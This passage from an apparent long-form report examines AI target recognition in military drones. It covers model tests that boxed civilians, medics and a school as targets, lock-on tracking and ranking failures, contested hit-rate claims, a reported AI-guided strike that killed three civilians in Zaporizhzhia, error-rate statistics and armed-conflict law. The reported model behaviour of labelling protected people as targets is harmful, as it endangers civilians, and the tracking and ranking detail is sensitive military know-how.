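|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

These figures are not error rates, because a response that boxed only a tank counts the same as one that boxed a medic. A model that declines to answer also scores low whether or not it can tell the two apart, so Astra's 6 per cent measures its reluctance to answer rather than its ability to distinguish them. The results also don't show why models boxed surrendering soldiers. A model may have missed the raised hands, or it may have seen them and boxed the man anyway because he was a soldier and the request was for military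 targets.

In a second exercise, the models only reported whether people were visible in images from an observation drone, and simulated strikes followed the positive reports. Most models continued after seeing the casualties. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to continue after simulated explosions had hit six people it reported, two of them small children and the others civilians or surrendering soldiers, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The models did not have to judge whether people were civilians, combatants or surrendering, so their role was similar to that of an ordinary person detector in an attack.

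Vals AI says it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in a deployed weapon. Small drones also do not carry such models, which Vals AI says are too large and slow for live targeting on board. It sees a more immediate danger in people using them to label large amounts of combat footage. If the larger model labeled an ambulance as a target, a compact detector trained on those labels would learn to do the same, and nobody would see the mistake by reading the drone's code.

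Anthropic's spokesperson said the examples clearly broke the company's rules, that it bans users who do this, and that more safeguards were coming. The company also said the test assessed image recognition, not competence in a real operation, and that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits such use of its public models and is developing further protections against drone misuse. Google said its models are not designed for these purposes and that it bars their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg.

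### Could a machine judge better than a frightened soldier?

The case for machines starts from the fact that soldiers under fire are afraid, tired and sometimes vengeful, and shoot people they should have spared. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine could wait for a clearer view before firing because it has no need to protect itself. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) makes a similar case. It expects software to recognise protected symbols, protected places, basic signs of surrender and potentially people who are hors de combat, and describes these problems as ranging "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example is a standard detector that finds the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital.

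A red cross on a tent is an easy case because it is large, standardised and put there to be seen. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) observes that most protected people carry no emblem, so a weapon would have to recognise that someone is wounded, unarmed or surrendering. It favours equipping weapons to do this, which moves the burden from the protected person to the attacker. That is a reasonable demand on attackers, but it depends on recognition that nobody has demonstrated at the distances and speeds of a drone attack.

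Opponents argue that better recognition would not solve the problem, because an image does not show a person's status. Two people kneeling over a body may be medics or soldiers taking its ammunition. A van arriving at a trench may be bringing shells or picking up someone's elderly parents. Telling the difference requires knowing the place, what happened there recently and how people there usually behave. Sometimes it also requires calling out and waiting for an answer.

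A reasonable reply is that soldiers cannot see intentions either, and that the law requires only a sound judgement based on the information available. An army could give software much of the relevant context, such as evacuation routes, the hours when farmers work and reports of recent fire. But somebody has to collect this context and decide how much weight to give it, and it becomes outdated while a drone flies without a communications link. No public test has given drone crews and software the same footage and counted the protected people each would have attacked, so the comparison with soldiers lacks a baseline.

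*The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'*, from Straight Arrow News, describes a US strike on 2 September 2025 that hit a boat suspected of carrying drugs, and a second strike that killed two survivors who, according to CBS News, had been waving overhead. Someone later described a similar case to the US military's new chatbot, which replied that an order to kill the two survivors would be unambiguously illegal. The legal question was easy to answer because the prompt stated that two survivors were clinging to wreckage. A drone would have to identify survivors from a few pixels, and there is no validated method for doing that. People can also disagree about what a wave means.

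Some of the disagreement disappears if the software may only call attacks off. If a recogniser wrongly detects raised hands or an emblem and aborts a strike, the attacker loses a target, whereas a wrongly authorised strike kills someone. Both camps could accept the abort function, but crews used to it may come to treat the absence of an abort as confirmation that the person below is a lawful target. A detector with unknown recall cannot provide that confirmation. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a similar division of roles in Western programmes, with software supporting detection, identification and navigation while people keep the decision to kill.

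### Limiting targets to military objects

Another option is to forbid autonomous attacks on people and let software select only objects. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets such as objects that are military by nature. The protocol permits attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a bus meets it only if someone uses it or intends to use it for a military purpose, or if it stands in a place of military importance, and the camera does not record those facts.

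Models can also mistake civilian buildings for military ones, because a school's walls, roofs and yard can look like those of a barracks from above. The third Vals AI exercise gave models real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. When asked only to identify military targets, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials, while OpenAI's three models never did. A US strike had hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

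The restriction works best for tanks, self-propelled guns and missile launchers, which have no civilian equivalent. It works poorly for trucks, pickups and minivans, some of which are on the target list of the ZIR module that Ukrainian drones use. Detectors can also make more errors on these vehicles. The infrared detector of Safdar and colleagues was wrong far more often about pickups than about tanks.

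Vehicles carrying protected people are the hardest cases for the rule. Armies build ambulances on the hulls of armoured personnel carriers. If the emblem is missing, muddy or on the far side, a detector is correct to label the ambulance "armoured vehicle", but a vehicle used only for medical transport is protected. An army truck may carry evacuated villagers or prisoners instead of ammunition. If one truck in a convoy of ten is carrying them, a drone whose detector recognises trucks perfectly attacks all ten. A crew may also climb out of a damaged tank and stand beside it with their hands up while the drone is still locked on to the hull.

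The software could check for people around the vehicle before it strikes. But a standing person seen from directly overhead is half a metre wide, and reaches 6 pixels across in the resized image only when the drone is 27 metres away, less than a second before impact. People inside the vehicle never appear in the image. The remaining risk to civilians may be small for tanks, since civilians rarely ride in them, but for trucks it depends on who is using the road that day, which somebody has to find out before the launch.

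## Locking on and choosing targets in deployed drones

Both armies in Ukraine now routinely use last-mile locks, in which a person picks the target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Drones whose software picks the target are still being tested in combat.

### Following a target that a person has picked

A pilot flies by video until a vehicle appears, then puts a box around it on the screen and confirms. The software saves the pixels inside the box as a template. In every new frame, it compares the template with patches of the image near the target's last position and moves the box to the best match. The distance from the box to the centre of the picture gives the steering command. On the daylight camera from the earlier examples, a box 50 pixels right of centre means the target is 3 degrees to the right.

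This kind of tracker doesn't need object classes. It follows a truck, a bush or a rock equally well, so the pilot has to pick the right object. Some trackers also run a detector, which moves the box back onto the vehicle when it drifts off.

The template has to change during the approach, because the 7-metre vehicle grows from 13 pixels long at 500 metres to 134 at 50 metres. Many trackers therefore rescale the template and refresh it in every frame:

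new template = (1 − α) × old template + α × current patch

The number α sets how quickly the template changes. If α is 0.05 and the camera records 30 frames per second, the pilot's original box makes up 21 per cent of the template after one second and 1 per cent after three, when the template consists almost entirely of the drone's own recent images.

### How a lock fails

Refreshing the template causes drift. If the box sits slightly to one side of the vehicle, some background enters the template, and the next match may move the box further towards that background. A tree that hides the vehicle for half a second would make up 54 per cent of the template in the example above, and the drone might then fly at the tree. The software can stop refreshing when the match is poor. But a vehicle that turns a corner and shows its side also matches poorly, so a tracker that refreshes only on good matches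 loses it.

The lock can also jump to a similar object. In a convoy crossing the camera's view at 500 metres, trucks 15 metres apart appear 29 pixels apart. A drone turning at 100 degrees per second shifts the whole picture by 56 pixels between frames. Unless a gyroscope corrects for the turn, the tracker has to search an area at least that wide, which includes the neighbouring trucks.

Combat footage published in January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes the case in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The footage alone does not show whether the tracker drifted or jumped.

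When cover hides the target completely, the software has to predict where it will reappear, usually from its last measured speed. Suppose a truck driving at 10 metres per second disappears behind trees for two seconds when the drone is 300 metres away. If the driver brakes hard, the truck may be almost 20 metres from its predicted position. By then the drone is 240 metres away, so the error spans up to 80 pixels.

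The drone can then hold its course, break off or search again. If it searches with a detector and accepts the nearest truck, it may strike one the pilot never picked, in which case a drone using a last-mile lock would have selected its own target mid-attack.

Moving targets are also harder to steer toward. A drone that always points at the target's current position has to turn more and more sharply as it closes in. A truck crossing at 15 metres per second moves across the view at 86 degrees per second when the drone is 10 metres away. Better guidance aims ahead of the truck, but it needs a steady estimate of the truck's motion, which drift and dropped frames disrupt.

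### Letting the software choose

For an attack in which the drone selects its own target, people load the detector, a list of classes, a confidence threshold and images of the terrain. The drone finds its way to the area by comparing its camera view with those images. There it runs the detector on frame after frame, drops detections below the threshold, ranks the rest and aims at the top one. It then has to track the object just as in a last-mile lock, so every failure described above can still happen, in addition to the detector's mistakes.

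Ranking can make those mistakes worse. In the invented example below, the software multiplies the detector's confidence by a priority that an army has given each class.

| Object | Reported as | Confidence | Priority | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | Launcher | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Tank under a net | Tank | 0.45 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Truck in the open | Truck | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |

The drone attacks the bush because a low-confidence detection of a valuable target outranks a high-confidence detection of an ordinary one. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.50 would exclude the bush, but also the tank. Ranking by confidence alone would send the drone to the truck, which is the least valuable target and belongs to the class most easily confused with civilian vehicles.

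A searching drone also gives the detector many more chances to be wrong than a last-mile lock, in which a person has already looked at the one object that matters. The detector in the invented test at the start made 0.05 false tank reports per image at a threshold of 0.60. At that rate, a drone that searches for two minutes and images new ground every second would make six false reports on average.

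In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a drone ranked targets itself and struck a vehicle. This is evidence that the sequence can run from start to finish, but one strike is not enough to estimate an error rate.

The Ukrainian test of ten unconnected drones, mentioned earlier, took place near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, adds that the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The account comes from a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, and the journal qualifies it with "if true."

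### The published hit rates

The most detailed figures come from the CSIS study of Ukrainian drones. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including the last-mile approach, raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. It also reports that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which matches only the low end of the increase implied by those ranges, since a rise from 20 to 70 per cent is a factor of 3.5 and a rise from 10 to 80 per cent is a factor of eight. CSIS adds that crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

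Another claim is that hit rates rise from between 30 and 50 per cent to about 80 per cent. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 lock-on module multiplies hit rates by two to five, Hindustan Times reports.

| Source of claim | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| Second claim | 30–50% | about 80% | 1.6 to 2.7 times |
| The Fourth Law | – | – | 2 to 5 times |

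The two claims with percentages give nearly the same success rate with the software and differ mainly in the rate without it. A novice pilot under heavy jamming misses far more often than an experienced one in a quiet sector. CSIS says that soldiers can learn the autonomous modes in 30 minutes to a day, which suggests that weaker pilots gain most. A fair test would give the same crews drones with and without the software, assigned at random in the same sector, but the CSIS study draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

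Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Launching more guided drones could produce such a rise even if the hit rate stayed the same or fell. For example, if 1,000 drones scored 500 hits in January and 20,000 scored 5,000 in September, hits would have risen tenfold while the hit rate fell from 50 to 25 per cent.

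The ministry also ran tests that month in which, according to Hindustan Times, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. At 30 metres per second, a drone would cover 500 metres in about 17 seconds. The newspaper doesn't report what share of the drones succeeded. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

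### Lock ranges

CSIS reports that recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Recognition at 1 kilometre would need a narrow lens or a cropped image, as would the 800 metres claimed for the ZIR module. With a 30-degree view, the 7-metre vehicle spans 25 pixels at 1 kilometre, and 8 after the frame is shrunk for the detector.

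A tracker can hold a spot too small for a detector to classify, if a person knows from a reconnaissance drone what the spot is. Some claimed ranges may be for that kind of lock. Those ranges would not apply to a drone that has to choose a target alone, because it cannot rely on another crew to identify the spot.

### What counts as a hit

CSIS notes that strike precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. Hit counts that use this standard can include drones that exploded beside a vehicle without stopping it.

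More importantly, a hit rate does not say whether the object was the right one:

chance of striking a real target = chance of choosing one × chance of hitting what was chosen

Suppose 100 drones select what they identify as tanks, and 80 hit what they aim at. With the invented detector's precision of 62.5 per cent, about 50 hit a tank and 30 hit something else. The hit rate is 80 per cent regardless of how many of the objects are tanks. In a last-mile lock, whether the target is a tank depends on the crew, whom wrecks and decoys can also fool.

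The ministry buys these drones and seeks foreign partners for them, and The Fourth Law sells its module. The officials and manufacturers whom CSIS interviewed have similar interests. Their claim that the software raises the hit rate is still credible, because jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds, when the software takes over. The module could also be worth buying even if the improvement is much smaller than claimed. The Fourth Law says it costs from 150 dollars and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. If that is right, the module pays for itself once 10 to 20 per cent more drones hit, for example 33 to 36 in a hundred instead of 30.

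### Doubts among developers and analysts

The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He said that machine vision normally worked for the final approach on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target, had trouble following moving ones, and carried cameras that could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

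His account conflicts with the 1-kilometre average in the CSIS study, which appeared before the institute's assessment. Different cameras could explain much of the gap, and so could different meanings of "lock", since his complaint was about recognition.

In 2024, the head of another Ukrainian drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms and pointed out that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so drones lost their link soon after launch. No tracker can fix this problem, because a last-mile lock helps only if the pilot still has a picture when the target comes into view. A hit rate that counts only drones that locked on would leave out those that jamming stopped earlier.

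Ukraine began purchasing 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. Meanwhile, both armies turned to drones that trail an optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect and which lets the pilot see the video feed until impact. These choices suggest that commanders did not yet trust the software enough to rely on it, although fibre also has the advantage that the pilot can still change his mind.

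These doubts are more than a year old. Last-mile locks have since become routine, and the ministry's test distance is 500 metres, the distance at which the manufacturer said recognition failed. However, the evidence of progress comes mainly from the ministry and the companies, and the institute has no newer independent trials to compare it with.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city roughly 14 kilometres from the front. One of them, a fixed-wing aircraft resembling a model aeroplane, killed three people. The regional military governor, the city's air defence commander and a crew on duty that day said that none of the drones transmitted radio signals, according to *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, El País' Spanish version of a New York Times investigation.

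Kramer (2026) investigated the strike in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, with access to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. They told him that Russian operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station without specifying a target there. Near the station, its software chose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks".

The drone hit the wall of an apartment building instead of reaching the tanks and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station.

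Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting software killing civilians.

### What the wreckage supports

Investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers on the drones, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. According to the officials, the module from the attack was unencrypted, so specialists could read its stored terrain images and the code for the types of target it could recognise, including propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian outlet, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article it summarises.

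The findings differ in how much they prove.

| Finding | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signal | A flight along a preprogrammed route |
| Camera and Jetson Orin | Navigation by landmarks |
| Stored terrain images | Navigation by landmarks |
| Code for recognising propane tanks | Little, if the officials describe it correctly |

The New York Times investigation acknowledges that a missing antenna alone proves nothing, but argues that a drone on a preprogrammed route would not need an Nvidia chip. Comparing camera images with stored terrain for navigation also needs a capable computer, which weakens that argument. The code is the decisive evidence that the software chose a target, but outsiders know it only from descriptions by Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. Bondar calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting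 with autonomous AI, but an independent examination of the code would be stronger evidence.

The drone's target in its last seconds is also an inference, because nobody has published a record of its detections on 6 July. The code lists what the drone could recognise, and local air defence officials say that Russia has targeted pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as military recruitment centres, in such tests.

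Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, the detector was trained on simulated images and then used in a real city. That difference between simulated and real images lowered scores in the tests of synthetic training data.

The drone could have missed even if recognition was faultless. The software may have recognised a tank correctly and steered straight at it with a building in between, because a box around a target does not show obstacles on the way. Or it may have seen the wall and turned too late. A fixed-wing drone flying at 30 metres per second and banking at 45 degrees has a turning radius of 92 metres, so it needs about 42 metres of flight to move 10 metres sideways. Recognition may also have failed, if the software lost the tank behind the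 building or mistook part of the wall for one.

The strike is therefore weak evidence of how often such software picks the wrong object. People chose a petrol station in a city, and if the software aimed at its propane tanks, it did what its developers had trained it to do. A drone flying to stored coordinates could have hit the same wall. Kramer writes that an AI-guided drone can be more accurate than one that flies to coordinates, but comparing them would require the number of test flights and where each ended, and neither side has published this information.

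*AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian news report, describes people in Zaporizhzhia hanging plastic sheeting at an angle over gas tanks to hide their shape from the drones' cameras. The report gives no evidence on whether this works, and the tests of camouflaged vehicles suggest that retraining on covered gas tanks would recover part of any lost accuracy.

### The V2U and other tests

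Another Russian fixed-wing attack drone, the V2U, carried one of these computers before the mass-produced Molniya did. Ukrainian intelligence thinks the V2U navigates by comparing live images with stored terrain photographs because jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

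Shortly before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya drone with only a camera and a computer had hit a Ukrainian installation. He had previously seen this setup only on the V2U, which he believes Russia uses to train its neural network, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

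It is unclear when the V2U began selecting its own targets. Ukrainian air defence experts told The New York Times that Russia began testing this several months before the Molniya flights of May 2026, and that some V2U tests covered only the last mile. But the Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian expert's May 2025 report that a Russian drone was detecting, classifying and selecting targets without an operator's approval. The drone carried a Jetson computer, navigated by terrain and flew in groups of two to six, and Russia launched 30 to 50 a day. The institute does not name the model, though the description resembles the V2U.

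If both accounts are right, either the drones of 2025 were a different type or their software did less than the first report assumed. Finding the same camera and computer in the wreckage would fit either explanation, because a drone that locks on to a target its operator has chosen for the last mile can have the same hardware as one that selects its own targets.

Encryption makes it harder to tell whether a drone chose its own target or only locked onto one. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's code because Russia had left it unprotected. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software to stop Russia from copying it, which would also stop outsiders from reading it.

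Ukraine has run such tests too. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told The New York Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. A drone without a link cannot report what it hit, so such claims depend on outside observers. Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film their own tests, and Ukrainian officials believe that spies in Zaporizhzhia report the damage. Footage from above can show the explosion, but not which other objects the software evaluated or why it ranked the target first.

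## What the error rates mean for lawful attacks

A drone that searches for its own targets looks at far more bushes, wrecks and civilian cars than tanks. Even software that rarely mistakes a car for a tank can therefore produce more false reports than correct ones.

### When most objects are not targets

Suppose drones examine 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, a base rate of 1 per cent. The software reports 90 per cent of the targets and mistakes 2 per cent of the other objects for targets. It therefore reports 9 targets and about 20 of the 990 other objects, so only 31 per cent of its reports are correct. If it mistook only 0.1 per cent of the other objects for targets, it would make about one false report, and 90 per cent of its reports would be correct.

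With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of non-targets wrongly reported, the general formula is

precision = b·r ÷ [b·r + (1 − b)·f]

The table shows the share of reports that are right at a recall of 90 per cent.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | 2% of non-targets reported | 0.1% of non-targets reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 90% |
| 100 | 83% | 99% |
| 500 | 98% | 99.9% |

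Developers who test on images full of military vehicles get results like those in the lower rows. The invented test at the start had 12 tanks among 40 objects, and the software wrongly reported 3 of the 28 trucks and cars as tanks. If only one object in a hundred were a tank, about 7 per cent of the software's tank reports would be right, even before counting its false alarms on empty ground.

The base rate also falls as an attack succeeds. If the drones destroy eight of the ten targets and the other objects stay in place, two targets remain among 992 objects. With the same software and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, the share of reports that are correct then drops from 31 to 8 per cent. To keep 99 per cent of reports correct at the original base rate, the software could wrongly report only about one non-target in 11,000.

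The harm from false reports depends on what the drones mistook for targets. If 15 of the 20 false reports were bushes and wrecks and 5 were civilian cars, the drones would attack 5 civilian cars for every 9 targets. If all 20 were bushes in empty fields, the army would waste 20 drones and probably hurt nobody. Testers therefore need to publish separate false alarm rates for civilian vehicles, people and empty ground.

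A person who checks each report can remove many of the errors. If a crew rejects 90 per cent of the false reports and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, about 8.6 real and 2 false reports remain, so 81 per cent are real. But the crew needs a working video link, and it sees the same picture as the software. A good decoy may fool both, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

### How many trials a low error rate needs

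If software makes errors at a true rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually ask how large p could be before a clean run became less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

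Even if the 300 trials all used civilian vehicles and the software never reported one as a target, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 1 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the vehicles it scans are targets, more than half of its target reports could then be wrong. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in 11,000 takes about 33,000. If one false alarm occurs, testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1 per cent.

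These figures apply to one set of conditions. A test that covers four kinds of weather, three kinds of light, three landscapes, and vehicles with and without nets has 72 combinations, so running 300 trials in each would take 21,600 trials. If testers instead spread 300 trials over all the combinations, each gets about four. Four trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 53 per cent.

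Testers can pool results from different conditions, but the pooled error rate then holds only for the same mix of conditions. Suppose the software errs on 0.1 per cent of objects in clear air and 20 per cent in fog. If 5 per cent of the test takes place in fog, the pooled rate is about 1.1 per cent. In a month when 40 per cent of flights meet fog, the error rate is about 8 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent, but video frames of the same object are not. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of frames of each object and ρ measures how alike the results for one object are, from 0 to 1. If 300 frames show ten vehicles 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 19 independent trials. Even if the system made no errors in those frames, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

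After retraining, the count of error-free trials has to start again, because the changed weights can produce new errors. A developer who updates a model every month and wants to show an error rate below 0.1 per cent each time would need about 100 independent, error-free trials a day. Testing on recorded footage is cheaper than flying, and old recordings can show whether an update brought back an old mistake, but not how it handles the vehicles, paint or nets that prompted it.

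### One model on many drones

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 drones each pass a different tractor of the same make, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a launcher. If their errors were independent, they would attack one tractor on average, and five or more in about one operation in 400. If all 20 carry the same model and see the tractors in the same way, they attack none of them 95 per cent of the time and all 20 the rest of the time. The average is still one tractor, but the drones now attack five or more in one operation in 20.

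Drones running the same software share some errors but not all, because they approach from different angles and in different light. Human crews also share mistakes when they work from the same briefing or fear the same ambush. But a pilot who mistakes a tractor for a launcher does not change what the other pilots see, and can warn them about the mistake. A second drone running the same software adds little evidence when it is sent to confirm the first one's report.

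Once developers fix the tractor error, they can also copy the corrected model onto every drone. But they first have to learn about the error, and attack drones rarely bring back a record of their mistakes. Drones with different models would share fewer errors, but developers would have to train and test more models.

### What the law of attack requires

Besides defining who is protected, the First Additional Protocol lays down rules for how armies choose and attack targets.

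| Rule | What it requires | Question an error rate can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives | How often does the software choose something else? |
| Indiscriminate attack (Article 51) | Do not use weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit | Can the drone tell targets apart in this place and weather? |
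| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | How many civilians is the attack likely to harm? |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Would another check or another weapon make fewer errors? |
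| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | Treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and presume that a house or school is not in military use | How often is a report like this one wrong? |

These rules use words such as "feasible", "excessive" and "doubt", which people have to apply to each situation, and none of them contains a percentage. Many states interpret "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

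A mistaken attack is also not automatically a violation. The rule of distinction forbids directing attacks at civilians, and a commander who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian truck for a military one has not broken it. The error rate affects what the commander could reasonably believe. A commander who knows that two in three reports are wrong, and that many of the wrong ones are civilian cars, can hardly claim to be directing the drones at military objectives.

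International judges have come close to setting a numerical limit on error for rockets and shells. In the 2007 *Martić* judgment, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that unguided Orkan rockets could not hit specific targets when fired at Zagreb from the far end of their range, where they could land about a kilometre off. In *Gotovina* in 2011, another panel treated 200 metres as the margin within which shells could still count as aimed at a military target. The appeal judges unanimously rejected that figure a year later because the judgment did not explain how the evidence led to it. A court judging an error rate for recognition software would need evidence about how that software performs in the conditions of the attack.

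The people who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions until impact. Attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Investigators concluded that the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator. After launch, no one can learn from such a drone that its target is protected, so the person launching it has to do all the checking in advance or rely on software that can abort the attack.

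States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. Since its July 2023 revision, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

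### Reviewing a weapon before use

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. A review of a self-targeting drone could approve it for some uses only, such as attacking tanks in open country when visibility exceeds 2 kilometres. The reviewers would need error rates for those conditions, based on far more than 300 trials.

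The article does not specify how to test a weapon, when an update turns it into a new one, or how many errors are too many. No international body checks the reviews, and states rarely publish them. Retraining is the hardest practical problem, because an army may update a model many times in a year while a full legal review takes months. One solution is to approve a set of tests and a range of conditions, then require each new version to pass those tests on fresh images before anyone flies it.

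The US military's own Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons realistically, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and retest them after changes. The weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input.

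Under the directive, most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are classed as semi-autonomous and generally don't need this approval, so a last-mile lock would fall into this group. The directive requires developers to minimise the chance and the consequences of unintended attacks, but it sets no maximum rate. A later administration can also change the directive, because it is department policy.

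### Three ways to derive a limit

One proposal is to ask whether a reasonable commander who knew the error rates would launch the drone. International judges already use a similar test for proportionality. In *Galić* (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. The test can account for context, such as the target's value and whether the area is full of refugees.

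The law is clear only at the extremes. Few people would defend a launch if two in three target reports were wrong and civilians lived nearby. If 90 per cent were correct, reasonable commanders could disagree, and the answer would depend on whether the false reports were of wrecks or buses. The commander also needs to know how common real targets are in the area that day, and the error rate from independent tests. A company's claim of "below 5 per cent false signals" provides neither.

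Another proposal is to require that the software make no more errors than soldiers do. This usefully compares the drone with what an army would otherwise use. But an army that could halve the errors by waiting for a second drone would not meet the duty to take feasible precautions just by matching an average soldier. The error rate per attack also doesn't account for the number of attacks. If software makes half as many errors per attack as human crews but lets an army attack ten times as often, it hits five times as many wrong targets.

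The same argument can favour machines. If fair tests showed that software with an abort function made fewer errors than crews flying without it, commanders who had such software would find it hard to explain why using it was not feasible.

Some designers would turn the doubt rule into a confidence threshold, so that the software attacks only when its confidence is at least 90 per cent. This limits the remaining doubt to 10 per cent only if the software's confidence is well calibrated on the mix of objects the drone meets. Suppose developers calibrate it on images in which half of the objects are targets. A confidence of 90 per cent then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a target. If only one object in a hundred in the search area is a target, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, and the software is right about 8 per cent of the time at that confidence. To be right nine times in ten, the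 drone would need a threshold of about 99.9 per cent.

Software can correct for the base rate if it has a good estimate, but a drone searching an unfamiliar area has none. The confidence score also does not measure legal doubt, because it does not account for a person's legal status or for objects missing from the class list. A threshold can therefore serve as a minimum condition for an attack, but a score above it does not remove that doubt.

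### The record of human targeting

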